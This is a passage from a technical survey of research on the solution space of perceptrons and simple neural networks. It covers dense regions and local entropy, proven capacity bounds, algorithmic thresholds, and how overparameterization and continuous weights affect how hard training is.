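The number of weight vectors grows with distance until half the weights differ, so if a dense region extends far outwards, the number of solutions should keep growing too. A dip means that solutions become scarcer beyond a certain distance from the core, even though there are more weight vectors. The core then has a definite size, and the solutions beyond the dip probably belong to other regions. Where the curve is negative, there are no solutions at those distances, so the core is completely cut off from the rest.

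Baldassi and colleagues therefore suggested that the densest cores lie in one huge connected region below 0.77, and that this region breaks apart above 0.77, leaving the cores isolated and hard to find. They called this speculation, and local entropy does not establish it, because local entropy only counts solutions and contains no information about paths between them. A curve that dips but stays positive still allows exponentially many solutions at every distance, and these could connect the core to the outside.

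The calculation is also inconsistent in the dip. It places two neighbours of the same reference solution closer to each other than to the reference, so any of the exponentially many neighbours could serve as the reference instead. But y was chosen so that the number of reference solutions grows more slowly than exponentially. The simple pattern of overlaps must therefore be wrong in that range. This supports the idea that the structure of the solutions changes near 0.77, but the calculation cannot describe the new structure.

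### High-margin solutions at the core

*Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021) explains where the dense regions come from by calculating what surrounds typical solutions with a given margin. A solution has margin κ if, for every example, the weighted sum has the right sign and its size, divided by √N, is at least κ.

A margin protects a solution against small changes to its weights. In the network with 10,000 weights, changing ten of them alters each weighted sum by at most 20, or 0.2 after division by √N = 100. If a solution has a margin above 0.2, all 3 × 10^33 weight vectors that differ from it in ten weights are therefore also solutions. A typical solution lacks this protection because many of its examples lie very close to the boundary between right and wrong. The margin guarantees solutions only up to a number of changes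 proportional to √N, but according to the replica calculation, the dense regions of solutions extend to distances proportional to N.

At a density of 0.5, the surroundings depend on the margin as follows:

- With a margin of zero, the solution is isolated.
- With a positive margin below about 0.03, it lies in a small dense ball, with an empty shell around the ball.
- Between about 0.03 and 0.04, there are solutions at every distance, but the curve still has a dip.
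- Above about 0.04, the number of solutions grows steadily with distance. The largest margin that any solution reaches is about 0.418.

High-margin solutions are exponentially rarer than others but lie closer together. Solutions with the same high margin are still isolated from each other if one considers only that margin, but solutions with lower margins fill the space between them, and solutions with still lower margins surround those. According to Baldassi and colleagues, the large dense regions form as the neighborhoods of many high-margin solutions merge.

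In a test at a density of 0.5 with ten networks of 2,001 weights, an algorithm designed to find the densest regions returned solutions whose local entropy was only slightly higher than the theory predicts for typical maximum-margin solutions. So the two kinds of solution seem similar, at least at this density.

### How firm the threshold is

Maximum-margin solutions give a simpler estimate of where the dense region breaks up, because the calculation does not need reweighting. The estimates do not agree exactly. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina, 2026) uses the overlap gap property to give another estimate, the density at which groups of solutions can no longer have certain intermediate overlaps.

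| Density | What happens there | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.729 | A dip appears around typical maximum-margin solutions | Replica calculation |
| 0.748 | An empty shell appears around them | Replica calculation |
| about 0.75 | The best heuristics in the table above stop succeeding | Simulation |
| 0.77 | A dip appears around the densest solutions | Replica calculation |
| 0.784 | An overlap gap appears for groups of solutions | Replica calculation, upper bound |
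| 0.79 | An empty shell appears around the densest solutions | Replica calculation, unreliable in this range |
| 0.833 | No solutions remain | Replica calculation, partly proved |

The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm works above a density of 0.77. Malatesta writes that no known algorithm has fitted the data beyond the point where the dip appears. This is consistent with the estimate of 0.77 for that point, but reinforced belief propagation exceeds the other estimate, 0.729. The lower estimate is based only on typical maximum-margin solutions, and rarer solutions can have denser surroundings. Malatesta also notes that the dip and the overlap gap appear at such similar densities that it is very difficult to tell which one stops the algorithms.

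The same pattern appears with more than two weight values. In *Learning may need only few bits of synaptic precision* (2016), Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues studied weights with integer values from 0 up to a maximum. Typical solutions were again isolated, but in every case they tested, dense regions that algorithms can reach existed up to at least 90% of the capacity. For weights of ±1, the figure is about 92% (0.77/0.833). When inputs and labels are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the capacity is 0.59 for weights of 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as the number of weight values grows. Most of this gain comes from the first few added values.

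Continuous weights are a more serious difficulty for the conjecture. In the negative perceptron, weights are real numbers and each weighted sum may fall below zero by up to a fixed amount. The set of solutions is then non-convex, so convexity no longer makes the problem easy. Malatesta reports that local entropy also changes form in this model at a certain density, but that this density does not predict where algorithms fail. Numerical evidence suggests that good algorithms find solutions up to the satisfiability threshold. The change in local entropy may therefore limit algorithms only in networks with discrete weights, while most networks in use are trained with continuous ones.

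### Algorithms that search for dense regions

If algorithms succeed by reaching dense regions, searching for such regions deliberately should help. The most direct way is to use local entropy as the objective. The 2015 study introduced Entropy-driven Monte Carlo, which changes weights at random and uses belief propagation to estimate how many solutions lie nearby. It favours changes that raise this estimate, rather than changes that reduce the number of errors.

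Baldassi and colleagues found that this search avoids getting trapped at densities up to at least 0.65. At a density of 0.3, on networks with N = 201 to 1,601 weights, the number of steps grew roughly as N^1.2, while simulated annealing often got stuck. They also reported an advantage over annealing on random 4-SAT with 8 clauses per variable, but this is weak evidence because annealing has since solved 4-SAT formulas at considerably higher densities.

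*Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues, 2016) avoids the cumbersome work of estimating local entropy at every step. When y is a whole number, $\mathcal{N}(\tilde w,d)^y$ is the number of ways to choose y solutions that all lie at distance d from $\tilde w$. The reweighted count is therefore an ordinary count of groups, each with one reference and y other solutions around it. An algorithm can search for such a group by running several copies of the network on the same data, with an attraction that keeps them close. This favors dense regions, since an isolated solution has no room for several different copies nearby. The attraction starts weak and gradually strengthens, so the copies first explore broadly and then settle into one region.

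They first applied this to simulated annealing, with three copies and a density of 0.3. For each wrong example, they counted the weights that would have to change to correct it, and used the sum of these counts as the energy, because a plain error count gives a local search too little guidance. The number of iterations grew roughly as N^1.7 with attraction and exponentially without it. For 6,401 weights, the fitted curves give about 400,000 iterations with attraction and 3 billion without, and none of the runs without attraction finished in a reasonable time. The experiment used ten training sets per size. It shows that attraction prevents trapping, but not that it extends the range of solvable densities, because the other heuristics reach densities well above 0.3.

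Gradient descent gives evidence on that question, but it must be adapted because binary weights cannot move by small amounts. The algorithm stores a real number for each weight and uses its sign as the weight. It calculates the gradient for the binary weights but applies the update to the stored numbers. Baldassi and colleagues tested this on a committee machine, a two-layer network in which several perceptrons vote on the label. Theirs had five perceptrons and 1,605 weights in total. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent fitted the data up to a density of about 0.3. Seven copies of the network that attracted one another reached almost 0.6, and at 0.6 they succeeded in half of the runs. On the single perceptron, in less extensive tests, the method reached at least 0.7. The updates need randomness, because without it the attraction would pull all the copies onto the same weight vector and the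 search would no longer favor dense regions.

The same idea helps to explain reinforced belief propagation, which worked for years before anyone knew why. Focusing belief propagation applies belief propagation to attracted copies and assumes that all copies behave alike. In each round, every weight receives an extra message from its copies. In the limit of infinitely strong attraction, its final states are exactly those of reinforced belief propagation, if the number of copies is set to match the strength of reinforcement. On the committee machine, focusing belief propagation detected dense regions up to a density of nearly 0.6, the same range in which attracted gradient descent succeeded.

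This agreement between two different algorithms supports the link between dense regions and success. But both algorithms look for such regions by design, so the agreement does not show that dense regions cause ordinary gradient descent to succeed. Baldassi and colleagues point to elastic averaging, a similar method for deep networks that trains several networks in parallel while pulling them toward a common reference. It improved both training and test error, but its developers also made other changes, so it is unclear how much the pull alone contributed.

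### Allowing some training errors

In practice, training often stops before the network fits every example. Malatesta and colleagues extended the theory to this case by giving a weight vector with E errors a statistical weight of e^(−βE). As β grows, each error reduces this statistical weight by a larger factor, and in the limit of infinite β only exact solutions count.

The calculation shows that typical weight vectors stay isolated even when some errors are allowed, at every finite β and every positive density. A small change to the weights pushes many examples across the boundary, and each new error lowers the statistical weight by a fixed factor, however narrowly the example crosses. As in the rough count above, this loss outweighs the number of possible changes at small distances.

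A smooth penalty can remove the isolation. Suppose the penalty for an error is proportional to the weighted sum's distance from the boundary, raised to a power γ. If γ exceeds 1/2, the penalty for a narrow error is so small that typical weight vectors are no longer isolated at finite β, although they become isolated again when β is infinite. The isolation also disappears among exact solutions if those with examples close to the boundary are given less weight, using a statistical weight proportional to each example's distance from the boundary raised to a power above 1. So typical solutions are isolated partly because of how one samples them. Practitioners train with smooth losses, not error counts, so the golf-course picture may be a poor guide to the weight vectors they find.

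Malatesta and colleagues then studied how the dense regions change when some errors are allowed. For groups of two, three or more weight vectors with equal mutual overlaps, they calculated the density at which a range of overlaps becomes impossible at a given error rate. This density is the threshold of 0.784 for exact solutions, and it rises with the permitted error. A dense region of weight vectors with a few errors therefore remains at densities where the dense region of exact solutions has already broken up.

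These values are only upper bounds. If a group of four weight vectors has the required overlaps, any three of them also form a valid group, so larger groups must disappear at the same density or a lower one. The calculated threshold falls at first as the groups grow, but then rises for large groups, which the true threshold cannot do. Malatesta and colleagues attribute this to the assumption of a simple pattern of overlaps and take the lowest value as their estimate. The problem is milder when more errors are allowed.

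To check whether algorithms can reach these regions, they ran reinforced approximate message passing, a close relative of reinforced belief propagation, on networks with 8,000 weights, using 60 training sets per setting. For each target error rate, they tuned the algorithm and recorded the density at which half of the runs succeeded. The success rate dropped sharply as density increased, and the drop occurred at higher densities when the target error rate was higher. The measured limits qualitatively follow the same trend as the calculated thresholds. In the version with a teacher, weight vectors from these imperfect dense regions also predicted new labels better than typical weight vectors did.

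## The binary perceptron: what has been proved about algorithms

The capacity of 0.833, the isolation of typical solutions and the rare dense regions first came from replica calculations and simulations. Mathematicians have now proved the first two results and part of the third. They have also designed algorithms that provably find solutions, but only at much lower densities than the best heuristics reach.

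### The capacity

For decades mathematicians could barely improve on the first-moment bound of 1. Kim and Roche lowered it to 0.9963 in 1998, and by 2024 the best bound was 0.847. The bound is hard to improve because the solutions for a given training set lean towards a common direction, which differs between training sets. As in 3-SAT, the average number of solutions is therefore believed to be exponentially larger than the typical number.

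Jian Ding and Nike Sun dealt with this by fixing an estimate of the common direction before counting. In 2019 they proved that solutions exist with positive probability at every density below the predicted capacity, and a separate theorem on sharp thresholds raised this to high probability. In 2024 Brice Huang proved that there are no solutions above the predicted capacity. Ding and Sun's proof assumed that a certain function of one variable is negative except at two points, and Huang's assumed that a function of two variables is never positive on an infinite plane. Ordinary computer arithmetic supported both assumptions but could not prove them because of rounding errors.

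Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both conditions with interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed upper and lower limits on every number. For Huang's condition, a change of coordinates maps the infinite plane onto a bounded region that a computer can check piece by piece. The function is exactly zero at one point, so numerical limits cannot determine its sign nearby. Near that point, Shmalo proved that an upper bound on the function curves downwards along every ray leaving the point. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600 for Gaussian inputs, which most of these theorems assume, and also for inputs of ±1.

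### The symmetric perceptron

A variant called the symmetric binary perceptron is easier to analyse. Each weighted sum, divided by √N, must lie between −κ and κ, instead of having a particular sign. *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues, 2022) connects it with discrepancy theory, which studies balanced divisions. An example is splitting N people into two teams that nearly match on each of M traits, where a person's weight is +1 if they are on one team and −1 if they are on the other.

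Let p be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between −κ and κ. Any fixed weight vector satisfies all M constraints with probability $p^M$, so the average number of solutions is $2^N p^M$. This shrinks to zero above the density

$$\alpha_c(\kappa) = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

For κ = 1, p is about 0.683 and the threshold is about 1.82. Here the first-moment bound is exact. Reversing every weight turns a solution into another solution, so the solutions have no common direction that would distort the average. Perkins and Xu, and separately Abbe, Li and Sly, proved that solutions exist with high probability at every density below this threshold.

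Even where solutions exist, they can be hard to find, especially when κ is small. An algorithm that Bansal and Spencer published in 2020 keeps the size of every weighted sum below K√M, where K is a constant. Since √M = √(αN), the algorithm finds a solution if α is at most (κ/K)². At κ = 0.01, solutions exist up to a density of about 0.14, but the algorithm is guaranteed to find them only up to 0.0001/K².

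Gamarnik and colleagues proved that stable algorithms fail in much of this range. For small κ, groups of solutions have an overlap gap starting at a density of about 10κ² log(1/κ). This is higher than the densities that Bansal and Spencer's algorithm can handle by only a constant factor and a logarithmic factor. At κ = 1, the proven gaps cover much less of the range, starting at a density of 1.71 for pairs of solutions and 1.667 for triples.

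*Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) describes later work that reaches a similar conclusion about all efficient algorithms, stable or not. That work assumes it is hard, in the worst case, to find approximately shortest vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). The hardness of random constraint problems rarely follows from worst-case assumptions.

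### Algorithms with guarantees

For the ordinary perceptron, it helps to multiply each example's inputs by its label. Every constraint then requires a positive weighted sum. Kim and Roche gave the first algorithm with a guarantee in 1998, called multistage majority:

1. Set about 99.5% of the weights by majority vote. A weight becomes +1 if its inputs, added up over all examples, give a positive total, and −1 otherwise.
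2. Calculate each example's weighted sum so far, and select the examples with the smallest sums. At a density of 0.005, this is about one example in 500,000.
3. Set the next 0.5% or so of the weights by a vote among the selected examples only.
4. Repeat with fewer examples and fewer weights each time. The number of rounds grows only as ln ln N.

At low density, the first vote alone gets almost every example right. It gives each example a small advantage on every weight, and these advantages add up over all N weights. An example's weighted sum, divided by √N, has an average of √(2/(πα)) and a standard deviation of about 1. At a density of α = 0.005 the average is 11.3, so a given example is wrong with probability about 10^−29. The later rounds are necessary only because the theorem concerns N going to infinity, where even such rare failures occur. At a density of 0.1 the average is only 2.5,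 and a single vote would get about 0.6% of the examples wrong.

Kim and Roche's guarantee holds below a density of 0.005. Li, Schramm and Zhou (2024), in *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron*, extended the guaranteed range to 0.1. Their algorithm first lets the weights take any value between −1 and 1. Among the weight vectors that fit the examples with a little room to spare, it picks the one that goes furthest in a random direction. This is a linear programme, a type of problem with efficient solution methods, and its answer lies at a corner of the allowed region, where at least N of the limits hold exactly. At most αN of these limits come from the examples, so at least (1 − α)N weights must be exactly −1 or 1. At a density of 0.1, that is at least 90% of the weights. A random walk then moves the remaining weights, fixing each one when it reaches −1 or 1 and avoiding directions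 that would stop the weights fitting an example with no room left.

The best guarantee so far comes from Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*. Their algorithm succeeds at every density below 0.327, although it works under a severe restriction. It is an online algorithm, which here means that it sees one input position at a time, with that position's values in all the examples, and must set the weight permanently before seeing the next. (In machine learning, "online" usually means seeing one example at a time.)

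Each weight can push the weighted sums up by only a limited amount. If time is scaled so that the whole run lasts one unit, the squared push, averaged over the examples, is at most 2/(πα). A majority vote spreads this push evenly over the examples. Jo and Lee's algorithm gives more of it to examples whose sums are falling behind, and reserves the last weights for correcting any sums that are still too low.

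The limit of this strategy can be found by replacing an example's weighted sum with a randomly moving point. The smallest average squared push that guarantees the point ends above zero is between 1.736 and 1.944. Setting 2/(πα) equal to these values puts the exact threshold for online algorithms between 0.327 and 0.367. Above the threshold, no online algorithm succeeds reliably, however long it runs.

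Reinforced belief propagation, which uses all the data at once, reaches about 0.74 to 0.75 in simulations, so the proven range still covers less than half the range that heuristics achieve.

The required margin also affects how close the guarantees come to the capacity. Li and colleagues showed that if every weighted sum, divided by √N, must exceed a large positive κ, their algorithm works at almost every density where solutions exist. Both the algorithm's limit and the capacity are close to 2/(πκ²). If κ is very negative, so that examples may be wrong by a wide margin, the capacity is much larger, but the algorithm's limit is only a fraction of order 1/κ² of it. An overlap gap rules out stable algorithms at densities higher than that limit by a factor of order (ln |κ|)².

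### Isolated solutions and large clusters

The rough count that makes typical solutions look isolated is only an average, so it does not prove that they are. One can instead choose a weight vector first and then draw examples that it fits, which makes it easy to show that the chosen vector is isolated. However, this procedure favours training sets with many solutions, so it describes typical training sets only if their number of solutions is usually close to the average. Perkins and Xu, and Abbe, Li and Sly, proved isolation this way for the symmetric perceptron, where that condition holds, but the approach fails for the ordinary perceptron.

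Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, found an argument that avoids the problem. They draw the number of examples from a Poisson distribution, which makes different kinds of example arrive independently. If w is a solution, a nearby weight vector w′ is also a solution only if no example arrives that w satisfies and w′ does not. The absence of such examples can only increase the total number of solutions, and so can only reduce w's share of them. The probability that a randomly chosen solution is w and that w′ is also a solution is therefore at most the probability that the chosen solution is w, multiplied by the probability that no such example arrives.

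Summing this over all nearby w′ gives almost the same sum as the rough count, but with the exponent halved, which is still small enough when N is large. Gong and Li conclude that at every positive density and every margin, all but a tiny share of solutions are isolated, meaning that reaching another solution requires changing more than some fixed fraction of the N weights. This property is called strong freezing, and whether the ordinary perceptron has it had been an open problem for decades.

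The share of solutions that are not isolated is at most about e^(−c√N), for some constant c > 0. The exponent contains √N because around √N examples lie so close to the boundary that changing one weight violates each one's constraint with a fixed probability. A solution is not isolated if at least one such change leaves every constraint satisfied. Solutions with exponentially many others nearby are much rarer still, which agrees with the local entropy calculations.

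Some of the exceptions form large clusters. Abbe, Li and Sly proved that at low densities a connected cluster stretches across almost the whole space of weight vectors, and that a version of multistage majority finds solutions in it. For the symmetric perceptron, they also proved that clusters with a diameter proportional to N exist at every density below the satisfiability threshold. Gamarnik and colleagues point out that such clusters exist even at densities far above those where any known efficient algorithm works, which complicates the explanation that algorithms succeed because large clusters exist.

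### Why stable algorithms miss isolated solutions

Algorithms might still find isolated solutions even though large clusters exist, because some isolated solutions might have a special feature that makes them easy to find. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* shows that, at any density, a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution, or a point close to one, with probability at most about 0.842 for large N.

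The proof compares the algorithm's outputs on two almost identical training sets:

1. Mix a little fresh noise into every input. A stable algorithm's output then moves only a short distance.
2. Suppose that the new output is an isolated solution. A small ball around the old output then contains exactly one solution of the new training set. Call the probability of this s.
3. An isolated solution has some example very close to the boundary, since otherwise one could change a weight without breaking anything. The noise pushes such an example to the wrong side about half the time. No single weight vector in the ball therefore solves the new training set with probability much above 1/2.
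4. Because no single vector dominates, one can divide the ball into two parts that each have a substantial chance of containing a solution. The product of the two chances is at least 2s²/9.
5. Nearby weight vectors tend to succeed or fail together, so a solution in one part makes a solution in the other more likely, not less. Both parts therefore contain solutions with probability at least 2s²/9.
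6. The ball can contain two solutions only when it does not contain exactly one, which has probability 1 − s. Hence 2s²/9 ≤ 1 − s, which gives s ≤ 0.842.

The limit is much stricter for a stable algorithm that nearly always finds a solution, since the probability that this solution is isolated must be close to zero. Gamarnik and colleagues had proved that multistage majority is stable, so at densities below 0.005 it finds solutions that are not isolated, with high probability.

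The theorem also covers polynomials of any degree that grows more slowly than N/ln N. By the usual rule of thumb for such polynomials, reliably finding isolated solutions should take nearly exponential time. But because the constant is 0.842, the theorem does not rule out an algorithm that finds an isolated solution half the time. Running such an algorithm repeatedly would not obviously make it reliable, because there is no known efficient way to check that a solution is isolated.

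El Alaoui and Gamarnik proved that stable algorithms cannot sample the symmetric perceptron's solutions almost uniformly at any positive density. For the ordinary perceptron, a similar conclusion follows from strong freezing. An almost uniform sampler would return an isolated solution nearly every time, and by the 0.842 bound, stable algorithms cannot do this.

### Online algorithms never find them

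It is unclear whether Jo and Lee's algorithm, which has the best guarantee, is stable, so the 0.842 bound might not apply to it. In *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, Li and Schoenbach (2026) proved that at every density and margin, the probability that an online algorithm outputs an isolated solution tends to zero, even with unlimited time. This result covers Jo and Lee's algorithm.

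Their argument is that once an online algorithm has set all but the last few weights, at most one choice of the rest can give an isolated solution, because two such solutions would differ in only a few places and so lie close together. To find an isolated solution, the algorithm must therefore choose the correct sign for every remaining weight.

The remaining inputs are interchangeable, since any of them could equally well have arrived next. Li and Schoenbach use this to show that a successful algorithm must choose nearly the same signs as a simpler rule, which treats each remaining input as if it were next and ignores the others. This rule's weighted sums are so spread out that the probability of exactly one valid completion approaches zero.

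The proof uses a much weaker definition of isolation than strong freezing does. A solution counts as isolated if no other solution lies within slightly more than (ln N)⁴ changes of it. The theorem also holds for the symmetric perceptron.

### What Lipschitz algorithms can achieve

These theorems describe which solutions algorithms miss, but not the highest density at which algorithms can succeed. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, found the exact limit on density for a broad class, Lipschitz algorithms. Changing the data by some distance changes a Lipschitz algorithm's output by at most a fixed multiple of that distance, and the multiple does not grow with N. The class includes many gradient methods and approximate message passing, when run for a bounded number of steps.

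Huang and colleagues assign each example a score that depends continuously on its weighted sum, and look for weights with the highest average score. They define a threshold for every density and every bounded score of this kind. Some Lipschitz algorithm comes as close to this threshold as desired, and none exceeds it by any fixed amount, except with exponentially small probability. Weights with higher average scores may well exist, but no Lipschitz algorithm finds them reliably.

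The value comes from imagining that the data start as pure noise and gradually become clear. At each moment, the provisional answer is the average of the algorithm's possible final outputs, given the data so far. The weighted sum of a randomly chosen example then moves partly at random, and the algorithm can steer it by a limited amount. With real-valued weights this amount is 1/α, so more examples leave less room to steer. With weights of ±1 it is smaller, because each provisional weight must also end at one of two values. The limit is the best score that any steering strategy achieves within this constraint, and Huang and colleagues construct a message-passing algorithm that attains it.

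The same picture shows what a "rare dense cluster" has to look like. If the data become clear in two different ways from some moment on, the two final outputs share a provisional answer up to that moment and separate afterwards. Repeating this gives the kind of branching tree that Huang and Sellke used for spin glasses. In the perceptron, Huang and colleagues identify rare dense clusters with trees that can branch at every stage. This condition is stricter than connectedness, which helps to explain how large connected clusters can exist where stable algorithms fail.

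The theorem does not directly give the highest density at which every example can be classified correctly, because a score that only records right or wrong is not continuous. Huang and Sellke treat exact constraints in a companion paper. Li and Schoenbach expect the message-passing algorithm to work at higher densities than Jo and Lee's 0.327, but confirming this will require solving the steering problem numerically for the ordinary perceptron. That solution would also show whether the heuristics' limit near 0.75 and the local-entropy estimate of 0.77 are close to the limit for Lipschitz algorithms.

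## Networks with more parameters than they need

If widening a network on fixed data takes it through impossible, hard and easy phases, then the hard phase forces people to use larger networks than their data strictly require.

### Widening a network with binary weights

Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks*, calculated these phases for a two-layer network. Each input consists of D random numbers, ξ₁ to ξ_D, and a teacher perceptron with D binary weights gives it a label. The student never receives these numbers directly. Its first layer converts them into N features,

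$$\tilde\xi_i = \operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{k=1}^{D} F_{ki}\,\xi_k\right), \qquad i = 1,\dots,N,$$

where the $F_{ki}$ are random numbers that never change. The second layer outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the features, and training adjusts only its N weights, each +1 or −1. Widening the student therefore adds features but leaves the data and the teacher as they were. The design imitates data such as images, where a few underlying quantities determine a much larger number of pixels.

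The phases depend on the density α, which here counts only the trainable weights, and on the ratio M/D, which measures how much can be learned about the teacher from the data. For M/D = 2, the replica method predicts that, as weights are added, solutions first appear at α ≈ 1.045 and a large, dense region of them appears at α ≈ 0.906. With 10,000 examples, the hard range runs from about 9,570 weights, where solutions first exist, to about 11,040 (about 15% more), where training should start to succeed.

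Solutions exist at densities slightly above 1, where random labels would be impossible to fit, because the features carry some information about the teacher's rule. As M/D tends to zero, the labels contain almost no information about the teacher and are effectively random, so both thresholds approach those of the binary perceptron.

Baldassi and colleagues tested the prediction with simulated annealing, focusing belief propagation, SBPI and BinaryNet, a form of stochastic gradient descent for binary weights. With D = 201 and 603 examples, none of these algorithms fitted all the data until the student was wide enough for the dense region to exist. This supports the idea of a hard range but locates its end only roughly, because the networks were small and the prediction is based on typical maximum-margin solutions. On the binary perceptron, reinforced belief propagation slightly exceeds the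 estimate based on such solutions.

In this model, even a very wide network keeps its bad solutions and does not become effectively convex. Typical solutions are isolated at every width, and they exponentially outnumber the solutions in the dense region. Extra weights only add the dense region, which is rare but which algorithms can reach. Simulated annealing can find typical solutions in small, very wide student networks, but it fails when Baldassi and colleagues enlarge the whole problem with α and M/D held constant, so success on a small network can be misleading.

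### When continuous weights remove the hard phase

Most networks have real-valued weights. In the simplest case, the spherical perceptron, the N weights can take any real values whose squares add up to N, so the possible weight vectors form a sphere. As before, the margin κ is the lowest value that an example's weighted sum may take.

When κ = 0, each example rules out half of the sphere. Malatesta explains that the solutions form an intersection of half-spheres, which is convex, so the shortest path between two solutions contains only solutions.

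Thomas Cover found the capacity in 1965 by counting the labellings of M points that a perceptron can reproduce. For inputs in general position, the probability that it can fit labels chosen by coin toss equals the probability that M − 1 coin tosses give fewer than N heads. This is exactly one half at M = 2N, so the capacity is 2. With N = 1,000, the probability is about 99% for 1,900 examples and 1.5% for 2,100.

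Efficient algorithms work up to this capacity. They can search the convex ball inside the sphere, then stretch the weight vector they find until it reaches the sphere. Stretching multiplies every weighted sum by the same factor, so sums that were at least κ stay at least κ if κ is zero or positive. This problem has an easy phase and an impossible phase, but no hard phase.

A negative margin allows each example to be wrong by a limited amount. If κ = −1.5, a sum of −1 is acceptable, but doubling the length of the weight vector turns it into −2, which is not. Each example removes only a small cap from the sphere, about 6.7% of its surface at κ = −1.5, and a sphere with caps cut out of it is not convex. Malatesta notes that the remaining surface can split into separate pieces before the last solution disappears.

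### Easy and hard densities at negative margin

In *Tractability from overparametrization*, Montanari, Zhong and Zhou (2021) study the effect of surplus parameters in the negative perceptron. They chose it as about the simplest non-convex learning problem for this purpose, with no particular application in mind.

*The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron* (2023) describes a core of high-margin solutions at low density, each connected to almost any other solution by a direct path that passes only through solutions.

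Montanari, Zhong and Zhou proved that a very simple algorithm works over a large range. It picks a random direction and, among all weight vectors in the ball that satisfy the constraints, finds the one that goes furthest in that direction. This is a convex problem. If the answer lies on the sphere, it is a solution. For large N, the algorithm succeeds below a density of

$$\alpha_{\text{lin}}(\kappa) = \frac{1}{\Phi(\kappa)}$$

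and fails above it, where Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below κ. At this density, a random weight vector violates on average as many constraints as there are weights. The formula gives 2 as κ approaches zero, which matches the capacity there, about 15 at κ = −1.5 and about 741 at κ = −3.

They also proved that, for very negative κ, solutions exist up to a density of about ln|κ|/Φ(κ) examples per weight. The ratio of the two thresholds grows without limit, but very slowly. By this formula, it reaches 3 only at κ ≈ −20, where the density is about 10^89. The formula is asymptotic and may be inaccurate at moderate margins, but it gives no reason to expect a very wide gap at densities anyone could test.

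Gradient descent succeeded at densities where this simple algorithm failed when Montanari and colleagues tested it at κ = −1.5, with 50, 100 and 200 weights and 1,000 training sets per setting. They used a smooth loss that compares each weighted sum with κ times the length of the weight vector. The success rate dropped more steeply in larger networks, which suggests that gradient descent has a sharp threshold of its own. At κ = −3, stochastic gradient descent stopped working in a range where the proofs do not establish whether solutions exist, so the experiment left open whether it reaches the capacity.

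### Where gradient descent stops

Measuring any remaining gap requires the exact capacity. The simplest replica calculation assumes that every pair of typical solutions has the same overlap, which is wrong for these non-convex problems near capacity. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2024), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, allowed a continuous range of overlaps. They calculated how quickly the logarithm of the volume of solutions falls as the margin rises. This rate grows as 1/(α_c − α) near the capacity α_c, so they plotted its inverse against α and extended the line to zero to find α_c. The calculation is exact in the physicists' sense, but neither the replica method nor this growth law has a proof in this setting.

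They applied the method to the tree committee machine, a two-layer network in which each hidden unit receives its own share of the inputs and the output weights stay fixed. In the limit of many hidden units, the capacity for random labels depends on the function each unit applies:

| Hidden unit | Capacity if all overlaps are equal | Exact capacity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (negative values become zero) | 2.934 | 2.650 |
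| Swish | 2.424 | 2.384 |
| Error function | 2.451 | 2.373 |
| Tanh | 2.356 | 2.305 |

These corrections can determine whether a hard phase seems to exist. If an algorithm for the ReLU network failed at a density of 2.6, the top 11% of the satisfiable range would seem hard under the simple calculation, but only the top 2% under the exact one.

For the negative perceptron, Annesi and colleagues found that gradient descent stops finding solutions before it reaches the exact capacity, or satisfiability threshold. Earlier numerical evidence had suggested that good algorithms can reach this threshold. Their explanation, which resembles the one for binary weights, is that gradient descent tends toward very atypical solutions and fails once it can no longer reach them, even though other solutions remain.

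A different algorithm may find the solutions that gradient descent misses. El Alaoui and Sellke (2020), in *Algorithmic pure states for the negative spherical perceptron*, designed one with three stages. It runs ordinary message passing, then takes many small message-passing steps that follow the nested arrangement of the solutions, and finally uses convex optimisation to repair the remaining violations. They proved that it works if the overlaps between typical solutions fill an interval without a gap.

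The algorithm returns a vector that satisfies the constraints but is too short. El Alaoui and Sellke expect this vector to be the centre of a cluster of solutions, and that centre lies inside the sphere. If κ = −1.5 and the vector has 90% of the required length, stretching it to full length weakens the guaranteed margin from −1.5 to about −1.67. This loss should vanish near capacity. At lower densities, adding made-up random examples could bring the problem close to capacity, and a solution to this harder problem would also solve the original.

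El Alaoui and Sellke could not prove that their condition ever holds. Annesi and colleagues calculated that it holds in part of the phase diagram, including high densities at mildly negative margins, but fails at strongly negative margins, where the overlaps of typical solutions have a gap. Such a gap removes the guarantee but does not show that the problem is hard, because the binary perceptron also has one at densities where algorithms succeed.

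Gradient descent fails at densities just below capacity, whether or not typical solutions have a gap. At mildly negative margins, these densities are therefore probably hard for gradient descent but not for every efficient algorithm, as with noiseless parity. At strongly negative margins, they may be hard for all known algorithms.

The best evidence on gradient descent in a committee machine comes from an experiment by Baldassi and colleagues. They trained a network with nine hidden units and real-valued weights on 10,005 examples, using the same kind of teacher and random features as before. Stochastic gradient descent and focusing belief propagation each solved fewer than half of the training sets when the network had fewer than about 3,600 weights (more than 2.8 examples per weight).

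Near this limit, different runs of gradient descent on the same data still found clearly different solutions. Baldassi and colleagues took these differences as a sign that solutions exist beyond the limit, because in a convex problem all solutions would draw together as the capacity approaches. That inference is weak for a non-convex network. In Annesi and colleagues' tree committee machines, only the largest overlap between typical solutions tends to 1 at capacity, so solutions in different clusters can stay far apart until they vanish. The width of this network's hard range is unknown without a calculated capacity for the network and these labels.

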